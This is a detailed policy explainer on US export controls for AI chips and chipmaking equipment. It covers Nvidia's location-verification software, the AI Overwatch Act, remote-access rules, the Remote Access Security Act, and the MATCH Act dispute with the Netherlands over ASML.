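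On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* earlier described a narrower step, in which cloud providers there reportedly had to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

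At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That was a small part of the market, since Megaspeed alone had imported a comparable number. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and didn't say which chip models it would cover, what would happen to a company that refused, or whether BIS would receive any data outside an audit.

Voltgrid News, citing the technology site Tech Times, reports that Fleet Intelligence supports signed identity checks only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If so, the Malaysian company could install the software on all hundred servers and still have no cryptographic proof that its 800 H200s were there. The H100 prototype suggests that the limit is in Nvidia's software, which Nvidia could change, rather than in older chips such as the H200.

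If the operator runs the tool, a signature stops it from reporting a chip that doesn't exist, but not from leaving a smuggled chip off the system. To detect the omission, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the chips that report with those sold to the operator, including sales through server makers and resellers. The requirement will be much more useful if Nvidia makes that comparison and tells BIS about any gaps.

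### Backdoors, privacy and buyers

Nvidia publicly objected to building controls into chips in August 2025, when some policymakers and commentators wanted exported chips to have kill switches. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers could use such features too, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

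China's internet regulator had by then raised the same subject. In the summer of 2025 it questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, claiming that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted about the accusation, some of his readers were skeptical (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). One asked how a GPU could receive a shutdown command when it doesn't handle the computer's networking. The question is fair for the GPU alone, but software elsewhere in the server could pass a command to the GPU.

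Nvidia's backdoor argument is strong against kill switches, because anyone who stole control of one could shut down the chips of hospitals and banks as well as those of smugglers. It is much weaker against a location check, which answers a message and cannot stop the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that a backdoor is hidden by definition, while the owner would know about this software and control it. The check could use the authenticated channels that Nvidia already uses to confirm a chip's identity, and would run separately from the customer's work. Nvidia itself now requires some customers to use location software, so it can hardly maintain that all such software is a backdoor.

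Any program that answers messages from outside can have bugs that an attacker might use to get further into a data center. Fleet Intelligence has an advantage over a secret feature because its code is open source and outsiders can look for those bugs, though an attacker may find them first.

The worry that location checks could lead to kill switches also has some basis. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that chips might slow down or deactivate after failing a check, once thorough testing has shown that the system is accurate and secure. AI Frontiers raises the possibility of chips that stop working in unauthorized places. The Chip Security Act doesn't require either feature, but foreign buyers have to consider how a later administration might use software that is already installed.

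A location ping reveals nothing about the data on a chip, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would not even show exactly where the chip was. Critics' comparison of location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in way for officials to read private communications, is therefore a poor one. Supporters compare it to iPhones, which owners can locate and disable if stolen, but that comparison isn't much better, because remote disabling is what Nvidia objects to. The larger privacy risk is probably the register of chips, locations and users that the bill would let the Commerce Department keep, since a thief or a hostile government could learn far more from it than from the pings.

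Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would impose major costs on trusted American companies and do little to stop the next DeepSeek. He prefers better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. Those measures would address remote access, which pings can't, but they don't show whether a chip is still in Malaysia a year after a well-vetted customer bought it. The available estimates also don't support his claim of major costs when the tracking is done with ping-based checks.

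Whether tracking deters buyers depends largely on what they get in return. AI Frontiers suggests that verification could make the US government more willing to approve sales to countries on good terms with both the United States and China. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about new rules "vilifying an entire region" and slowing business with honest customers. But he was ready to adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it would help those customers get approval for their chips.

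## What would the AI Overwatch Act change about chip sales and cloud access?

The AI Overwatch Act would legally ban Blackwell sales to China, which BIS currently refuses to license as a matter of policy. For weaker AI chips such as the H200, BIS would have to notify Congress 30 days before granting a license. Congress could stop a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The version prepared for the defense bill reportedly also covers remote access, which BIS began to restrict in November 2026.

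### The H200 decision

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if 25 percent went to the US government. Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act 11 days later. His first draft required the administration to notify Congress of processor sales to adversaries if the processors were at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

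BIS put Trump's decision into effect on January 15, 2026, six days before the committee approved the bill. The rule as filed with the Federal Register also requires exporters to certify that chip factories will not divert capacity from American customers to fill the Chinese order. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must also give BIS a list of customers in China and certain other countries who will use the chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy is hard to enforce and gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have.

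Faisal reported in December that Nvidia had since stopped selling H200s under these licenses and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Faisal did not give a total for earlier H200 sales. The company still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, so canceling the H200 licenses would cost Nvidia little now. The bill matters more because it would limit what this administration or a later one could approve, for instance in a trade deal.

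### Two tiers of chips

In June 2026 Mast offered the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has the main features that Roll Call reported from the January markup: a performance threshold for requiring a license, a higher threshold for a ban, and a way for Congress to block licenses. Some details may have changed since then.

The amendment would apply to sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to companies headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips are going. The Secretary of State could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. Every sale of a "covered" chip would need its own license, because BIS could not issue a general license for many sales at once. BIS would have to deny all license applications for the more powerful "restricted" chips.

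| Chip | Deciding feature | Tier | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Memory speed of about 4,000 gigabytes per second | Covered | Possible after review |
| H200 | TPP of about 15,800 | Covered | Possible after review |
| B200 (Blackwell) | TPP of about 36,000, above the limit of 21,000 | Restricted | Banned |
| A new chip as fast as the H200, first sold in 2027 | TPP above 4,800 and first marketed after January 1, 2026 | Restricted | Banned |

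The H20 falls just below the amendment's limits on processing power, but its memory bandwidth is well above the separate limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. The stricter limit for new chips addresses Nvidia's practice of designing chips to fit just under the controls, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20. Nvidia could still design a new chip for China, but only one with far less processing power than the H200.

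On the day the bill became law, existing licenses for covered chips would end, and BIS would have to refuse new applications within one business day. The refusals would continue until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". In it, the department would have to assess, among other things, whether China would scale back its own chip production if it could buy American chips. The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly if it wanted to allow H200 sales, or delay it to keep the pause going indefinitely.

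BIS could not change the thresholds until two years after Commerce submitted the strategy. It would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee and would have to consult Congress 30 days in advance. If Commerce submitted the strategy on March 1, 2027, H200 licensing could resume on March 15, but BIS could not change the thresholds to allow Blackwell sales before March 1, 2029. That fits Gregory Meeks's description of the January version as stopping those sales for at least two years.

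### One license application

Suppose the pause has ended and a manufacturer wants to sell the hundred servers from the earlier example, with their 800 H200s, to a buyer in Shanghai. BIS and the other departments would first decide whether they wanted to approve the sale, much as they do now. If they refused it, Congress would not review it. If they wanted to approve it, BIS would send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, and would have to certify that:

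- the buyer has never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities, even indirectly, and will not do so;
- the sale will not harm the US defense industry or leave American buyers short of chips or parts such as high-bandwidth memory;
- the sale will not harm the US lead over China in total installed computing power;
- the sale will not harm US national security.

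BIS would have to include its supporting analysis and explain how the license dealt with Chinese laws that require companies to help the security services. A large Chinese cloud company with government customers would have trouble meeting the first condition. The condition on computing power is even stricter if BIS takes it literally, since every chip installed in China narrows the American lead a little. BIS would more likely argue that 800 chips make no meaningful difference. That argument gets weaker as orders grow, and the amendment doesn't specify a threshold.

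If the committees received the papers on March 1, BIS could issue the license on March 31. The wait doubles to 60 days for papers that BIS submits between July 10 and September 7, a period that includes Congress's summer recess. If BIS submitted the papers on July 10, it could not issue the license until September 8.

To stop the sale, a member would introduce a joint resolution prohibiting it. The resolution could reveal the type and number of chips and the buyer's name, but no other licensing information. Both chambers would have to pass it in the same form, and it would have to become law within 30 days of the notification. Mast's amendment provides no fast-track procedure, so a committee chair could decline to take up the resolution, and opponents in the Senate could filibuster it. Ending a filibuster normally takes 60 of 100 votes.

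The president would probably then veto the resolution, because the license would come from the president's own administration. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a measure, so Congress would have to pass the resolution within about two and a half weeks to be sure of meeting the deadline, and even that would leave no time for an override. Congress could still pass a law against the sale later, but the servers might already have reached China.

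Congress can already pass a law to block any sale. The bill would give it advance notice, details of the buyer and a month in which BIS could not issue the license. That may discourage an administration from approving a sale that would embarrass it, but it would not stop a president who is determined to approve the sale.

### The comparison with arms sales

Supporters present the review as an established procedure. FDD Action (2026) wrote that the bill would apply "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales". The two processes do share a 30-day notice period and a joint resolution, but they differ in ways that matter:

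| | Arms sales | AI chips, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Which sales Congress reviews | Those above set dollar values | Every license for a covered chip |
| Senate procedure | Senators can force a vote | Ordinary rules |
| Emergencies | The president can skip the wait | No exception |

The chip review would therefore cover more sales than the arms review does, but would give opponents a weaker way to block them. Even under the stronger arms review procedure, Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers passed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019, President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the override votes failed by much wider margins.

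Congress has had more influence on arms sales through an informal custom in which the State Department consults senior members of the relevant committees before it sends a formal notice. Their objections have delayed or changed some sales. Mast's amendment doesn't require such consultations for chips, though BIS might start them to avoid public fights.

The 1976 law originally let Congress block an arms sale with a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires Congress to pass a law to overturn executive decisions, which the president can veto. Congress changed the arms-sale procedure to a joint resolution in 1986. Mast's amendment also uses a joint resolution, so it doesn't conflict with *Chadha*.

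Two other constitutional objections look weak. One is that reviewing individual sales intrudes on the president's control of foreign policy, which echoes David Sacks's complaint that the bill would limit Trump's options with China. But the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and BIS's licensing authority comes from a statute that Congress can change. Sacks's complaint is stronger as a policy argument, because American negotiators could no longer offer China Blackwell chips in return for something else, though many of the bill's supporters want to rule out such trades.

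A company named in a resolution might also argue that Congress punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Courts have been reluctant to treat security restrictions as punishment. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected that argument from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, after Congress barred federal agencies from using its products.

The practical objections are stronger. Darrell Issa worries about delays to production. For one order the delay would be modest, since 30 days is short compared with the year or two between Nvidia's chip generations. But the amendment sets no minimum size, so an order for a single server would need the same certifications and wait as an order for ten thousand. Issa suggests moving the review to the start of the process, which would let Congress and BIS work at the same time. But Congress would then spend time on applications that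 BIS was going to refuse, and it would have to judge the others before BIS had settled the license conditions.

An August 2025 bill from Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would avoid the veto problem by blocking sales by default. According to Congress.wiki's summary, it would block each shipment of advanced AI chips to China, with narrow exceptions, unless Commerce approved it and Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it. Opponents would only have to prevent a vote, which would leave the president nothing to veto. But because Congress would have to act on every shipment it wanted to allow, the bill would amount to a near-total ban.

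### Allies and American cloud companies

The amendment would leave most sales to companies in allied countries under the existing rules, unless the buyer's parent company was in a country of concern. "Trusted" American companies would no longer need certain licenses to send AI chips, including Blackwells, to data centers they own and control abroad. The exemption would not apply in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

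BIS would have 90 days to write the standards. A trusted company would have to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company. It would also need good physical security, checks on its customers and remote users, and a yearly audit or attestation. Companies building in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates could benefit most, because BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips there even when the owner is American.

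Allied companies would get no such exemption at first. BIS would only have to "consider options" for extending the program to some allied countries, so a French cloud company could face more paperwork than an American competitor building in the same city.

The exemption also has a gap that Mast could not have anticipated in June. It lists two sections of the export regulations, but in November 2026 BIS put its license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers in a new section, 744.24. Unless negotiators updated the text, a trusted American company would still need a license for chips it planned to rent to Chinese companies above the rule's threshold.

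### The version for the defense bill

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the bill in the Senate. He secured a place for it in the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). House and Senate leaders then negotiated a joint version. Faisal described its main terms on December 4, before the leaders released the text:

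| | Mast's text, June 2026 | Defense bill, as reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Banned; BIS could change the limits two years after the strategy | Banned for at least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips | 30-day review by Congress | 30-day window for Congress to block licenses |
| Remote access from China | No general restriction | Language aimed at Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |
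| Existing licenses | Canceled | Not reported |
| Pause until Commerce submits a strategy | Yes | Not reported |
| Exemption for trusted American companies | Yes | Not reported |

The ban on Blackwells appears to be shorter, but how much shorter depends on when the 18 months begin. If they begin with the president's signature on, say, December 20, 2026, the ban would last until at least June 20, 2028. If they begin when a strategy is submitted, as in Mast's text, the ban could last much longer. After the ban ended, BIS's own presumption of denial would still restrict sales unless the bureau changed it.

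Congress also has to decide whether the final text will give it a fast-track vote on licenses. Such a vote would at least let senators force their colleagues and the president to take a public position on a sale.

### Why renting chips abroad was legal

US export controls have traditionally applied to goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. When a Chinese developer rents H200s in Malaysia, the chips stay there. The developer sends data to them over the internet and downloads the result of the computation, which may be a finished AI model.

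BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The position made sense when cloud customers mostly rented ordinary servers, but it left a serious gap once the United States began restricting chips because of what people could compute with them. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for buyers who can't import the chips.

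The gap also weakened the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy advanced AI chips, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian-owned operator.

### What the November 2026 rule does

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap by controlling the chips, without treating the rental itself as an export. Exporters need a license for the chips if they know that a data center will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

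The threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is well below the cluster used for DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model, which was trained on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million. But the rule adds data centers together only if they are linked, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators without any of them exceeding the threshold. The rule probably limits training more than everyday use of finished models, which can easily run at separate sites. Training one large model across separate sites is difficult because the chips need very fast connections.

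According to Morrison Foerster, the rule is harder to avoid because it binds later holders of the chips, even those that had no part in the original sale. It also still applies when American chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content is not available.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold and miss the February deadline for a license will "face future export restrictions". That is a strong threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year or two, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. The rule also comments on whether earlier data-center projects with Chinese remote users were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements open to challenge. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion can argue that BIS had told them renting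 was allowed.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It would amend the 2018 export control law to let BIS control foreigners' access to American technology over the internet as well as physical shipments. BIS could use this power when someone's use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie.

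The November rule appears not to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data center in Virginia, for example, because no one exports those chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for the rental itself, wherever the chips were. Clear authority from Congress would also make it harder for a cloud company to argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers.

But the act would only give BIS a power, and the bureau would still have to write rules to use it. Latham & Watkins expects that cloud companies will need to prepare for those rules, and the biggest task would probably be finding out who ultimately owns each customer. A Chinese developer can rent computing power through a new company in Singapore, the same way a smuggler can buy chips.

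The Senate version, S. 3519, has two Republican sponsors, David McCormick of Pennsylvania and Tom Cotton of Arkansas, and two Democratic sponsors, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Chris Coons of Delaware, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill's aim but recommends broadening its definition of cloud infrastructure. A narrow definition would let providers avoid the controls by selling the same computing power in a different form.

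McCormick also backed the remote-access language in the defense bill, so that language may resemble S. 3519. If it only authorizes BIS to restrict access, Chinese companies' access to rented chips will still depend on the November rule and on how BIS revises it after the comment period. If the language instead requires BIS to restrict access, a later administration could not restore that access just by withdrawing the rule.

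## What would the MATCH Act require of allied toolmakers?

The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a deadline to restrict chipmaking equipment for China as tightly as the United States does. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to that country's machines. The House committee's text allows 240 days, but the version negotiated for the defense bill reportedly allows 150. Most of the dispute concerns the Dutch company ASML and the repair of machines that Chinese factories already own.

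### The machines

Controls on Nvidia's chips matter less if Chinese companies can make good substitutes, and for that they need the right factory equipment. The most important machine is the lithography tool, which projects the image of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch material away or deposit new layers, following the pattern. A factory repeats this dozens of times to build one chip.

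Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that matter here use 193-nanometer light. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

Chinese chipmakers partly make up for this by using an immersion machine several times on the same layer. The method is slow and spoils more chips, but SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has used it to make processors for Huawei. China relies on just 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026). Because China already has these machines, Brian Mast overstated the case when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April,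 "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips". But China would struggle to add many more, or to keep the old ones running, without foreign suppliers.

Those suppliers are few. ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition, and KLA, another American company, leads in inspection tools. All of them depend heavily on China:

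| Company | Country | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | About 36 percent of revenue in 2024; about 20 percent expected in 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Roughly 40 percent of revenue in the year to March 2025 |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | United States | About $19 billion combined in 2025 |

The American total comes from *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an unsigned explainer. The total is plausible because each of the three companies got roughly a third of its revenue from China.

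### The gap between American and allied rules

An American company needs a BIS license to send almost anything to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan mostly control particular machines, so their companies can often sell the same factory less advanced equipment, parts and repairs. The United States could restrict many of these sales through the foreign direct product rule, but in December 2024 it exempted equipment from both countries.

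FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) makes the same argument as Michael McCaul about the burden on American toolmakers, and adds that front companies can get around controls aimed at particular factories. A buyer can order a machine for an unrestricted factory and then move it to a restricted one, an option that a countrywide control removes.

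John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, promises "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. The sales figures only partly support him. Three American companies still sold about $19 billion worth of equipment in China, so American companies haven't lost that market. But company totals don't separate sales to advanced factories from sales to ordinary ones, so we can't use them to determine how much business moved to Dutch and Japanese rivals after the US controls began.

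### What the bill covers

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on April 2. The House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from a milder replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Members then adopted one more Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), so the approved bill may differ from the replacement in some details.

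The replacement text would restrict "key chokepoint" equipment throughout China and the other countries of concern. This equipment consists of machines and components that none of those countries makes in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Commerce and State Departments would list it each year, but the text would require them to include certain items. The original bill named all immersion DUV machines. The replacement appears to cover them too, because it cites an existing classification for lithography tools but omits that classification's test of how precisely a machine aligns one layer with the next.

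When deciding which parts to list, the departments must consider DUV light sources, lasers, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer flat. If they leave one off, they must explain why and certify that the government has no information showing it belongs on the list.

A stricter rule would apply to "key" factories, where the restriction extends to nearly every item with any American content or technology. Three groups of factories count:

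- those in countries of concern that make advanced chips, roughly the 16- or 14-nanometer generation and newer for processors, plus dense memory chips;
- those of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, where US rules already restricted them on January 1, 2026;
- those of any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.

The original bill also named Huawei and Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, and covered companies that merely had a research agreement with a listed firm. The replacement would still cover a Huawei factory that made advanced chips, but probably not a Hua Hong factory that made only older ones.

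Both versions exempt advanced-chip factories that foreign companies already own and run in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. The exemption ends if a Chinese company takes over the factory, and it does not cover new factories.

### The deadline

Under the committee's text, talks with allies would start as soon as the bill became law. If the president signed it on December 20, 2026, the departments would have until March 20, 2027 to list the equipment and factories and until April 19 to report on the talks. By August 17 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had matched the US controls, or name those that hadn't.

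The Commerce Department would then have to act against the countries on that list. It could claim jurisdiction over a finished machine because of its American content, or restrict what a foreign company may do with American components. ASML would be vulnerable to the second approach because its machines use light sources made in San Diego by its subsidiary Cymer. Commerce could also cancel the exemptions for allied countries. BIS would write to the toolmakers' chief executives to explain their obligations and the penalties.

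An ally that later adopted equivalent controls could get the US controls lifted. If it then weakened its rules or granted licenses too freely, Commerce would have 60 days after making that finding to restore the US controls.

The versions differ in how much time they give allies and how they treat repairs. The Senate version is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), and Faisal described the version for the defense bill on December 4.

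| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House committee text, April 22 | Defense bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing at key factories | License, normally refused | License, normally refused | License | License |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years | Not reported |

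A deadline of 150 days is short by past standards. After the US controls of October 2022, Japan took 289 days to bring equipment controls into force and the Netherlands took 329. Neither country copied the American rules in full. The committee's deadline of 240 days, even with the 60-day extension, would also have been too short for the Netherlands.

More time for diplomacy also gives Chinese factories more time to buy machines before the rules change. Commerce could therefore grant the extension only if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the US government had acted to prevent stockpiling.

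Baumgartner offered a slightly revised text for the House defense bill in June. It kept the 240-day period but required the departments to consult allies when drawing up the equipment list. It also let the departments keep several reports and certifications confidential, which could help a government that wants to cooperate without announcing it.

### One machine in Shanghai

Suppose SMIC uses an ASML immersion machine to make advanced chips in Shanghai, and the machine needs a new light-source module, a software update and recalibration. SMIC also wants to buy a second machine.

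The Dutch government currently makes most of these decisions. ASML needs a Dutch export license for the second machine, under rules that the Netherlands introduced in 2023 and widened in 2024. Whether it needs one for the module or the software depends on how Dutch rules classify them. ASML's engineers in China can do much of the routine work.

Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands could adopt matching rules and keep issuing the licenses itself, or it could refuse and have BIS impose US rules. If it refused, SMIC's requests would fare as follows:

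| Request | Bill as introduced | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Second machine | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| New light-source module, sent from abroad | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Recalibration | US license, normally refused | US license, no stated presumption |
| Remote software fix | US license, normally refused | US license, no stated presumption |

Both texts define servicing to include installation, repair, remote diagnosis, training and passing on good maintenance practices, so ASML could not avoid the rule by coaching SMIC's technicians over a video call.

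Faisal reports that the negotiated version makes a concession, replacing near-certain refusal of licenses with an ordinary license requirement. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The House committee had made the same change in April, while the Senate bill kept the policy of refusing licenses. If Faisal's account is right, negotiators took the House's position on servicing and the Senate's deadline.

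The concession's value depends on details that are unclear from the reports. Under the House text, BIS could license an engineer to open a machine in Shanghai but block the part needed to fix it, because sending a part from abroad counts as an export. The text also requires an annual certification that servicing applications are reviewed under "the same standard". That could mean the same standard in every allied country or the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. The second reading would undo most of the concession.

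Even on the milder reading, BIS would decide case by case whether SMIC's machine could be repaired. An administration could refuse all repairs, approve all of them, or offer them to China in a trade negotiation.

Chiu argues that existing export rules already offer a response, so BIS may not need a new law to restrict servicing. One such rule, General Prohibition 10, which the bill mentions, forbids anyone from servicing an item they know was exported in violation of US regulations. But it would be hard to apply to machines that ASML sold legally, which the MATCH Act would also cover.

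### The case for compelling allies

Supporters of the bill want to stop China from building up its own chip production with allied help. In April the House Select Committee on China recommended passing the MATCH Act in a report on how China acquires chip technology, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. If only American companies withdrew, Chinese factories could buy many of the same tools from Japan, and the United States would lose sales without gaining much security. The committee's text reflects this concern by stating that nothing in it directs the government to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice.

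Servicing matters to supporters because a ban on new sales would not affect the 343 machines already in use. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, and a factory that could not get these would gradually produce fewer usable chips. The effect would be delayed because Chinese factories can stock parts and have learned to do some of the servicing themselves.

Chiu also argues that continued American and allied servicing speeds up China's development of its own immersion machines, which are not yet ready for production. One likely reason is that a new lithography tool has to be tested in a working factory, and the rest of that factory still depends on foreign equipment. The bill's ban on supplying Chinese toolmakers addresses the same problem more directly, because those companies also need foreign lenses, lasers and other parts.

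### Sovereignty

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making its decisions. On November 27, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that he also called it "extremely unwise" ahead of a technology summit on December 2. It also reports that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen insisted in Beijing on November 25 that the Netherlands make its own export-control decisions, and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns on November 30. People's Daily Online is owned by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the dispute, but its account is consistent with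 Jetten's November 27 comments.

Members of the Dutch parliament back the government, and some want European measures to protect companies like ASML, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes.

Japan has a similar stake, through Tokyo Electron and Nikon, but most of the public argument has come from the Netherlands. Faisal's December article names Tokyo Electron as a target of the bill but reports no response from the Japanese government. The lack of a reported response doesn't show that Japan would comply. Its 2023 controls cover 23 types of equipment and do not name China, so rules aimed openly at Chinese factories would be a real change of policy.

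The Dutch are right that Washington would decide. The bill lets an ally keep its own licensing system only if the results match those of the American system, and even under the softer servicing rule, ASML would still have to ask BIS. Supporters can reply that the United States has long controlled foreign products made with American technology, and that the Netherlands benefits from those American parts. That argument is stronger for controlling the parts than for controlling a Dutch engineer's repair visit.

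American pressure could also hinder the kind of diplomatic agreement that the Senate bill itself calls "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". A prime minister who has publicly called the American demand unacceptable will find it harder to accept within 150 days. But the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 followed months of American pressure, so pressure does not rule out agreement.

### Lost sales

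ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which cites the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. That would be close to everything the company sells in China. ASML's revenue in 2025 was about €33 billion, and 20 percent of that is roughly $7.5 billion, though the company has been growing. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because existing foreign-owned factories could keep buying, and so could ordinary Chinese factories that use older lithography machines. If BIS granted some servicing licenses, ASML would also keep part of its repair business.

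ASML has also become less dependent on China, whose share of its revenue is expected to fall to 20 percent in 2026 from about 36 percent in 2024, even as total revenue has risen. The company could absorb the loss, but the Dutch economy would bear a cost for a policy that Dutch voters didn't choose. The bill offers no compensation and would only have the departments assess what "additional incentives" allies might need.

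For American toolmakers, the $19 billion figure is also an upper limit, since it includes ordinary factories and equipment that the bill might never list. They would lose some sales if Commerce added more of their products to the controls, but they would benefit if the bill stopped Japanese and Dutch rivals from taking orders that American companies already have to refuse.

### Replacing foreign tools and American parts

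ASML argues that a forced cutoff would speed up the development of China's own equipment, 凤凰网 reports. Chiu writes that leading Chinese chipmakers may receive a domestically built immersion machine before the end of 2026, but according to the unsigned explainer, analysts don't expect China to replicate DUV lithography before about 2030. Both can be true, because delivering a first machine is much easier than delivering hundreds that run reliably all day.

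The timing makes ASML's argument a weaker reason to reject the bill. China was developing these machines while ASML was still selling and servicing its own, so continued trade has not stopped that work. A cutoff would still give Chinese factories a stronger reason to accept worse domestic machines, and their orders would help the makers improve. The argument is strongest for etching and deposition, where Chinese companies are much closer to the leaders than in lithography.

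The bill partly allows for this by leaving out equipment that China already makes well. Under the Senate version, a Chinese tool counts as comparable if chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's, and if production could meet 75 percent of demand from the countries of concern. But immersion machines stay on the list whatever the result, so ASML would still be unable to sell them to Chinese customers even if China's own machines became good enough in 2029.

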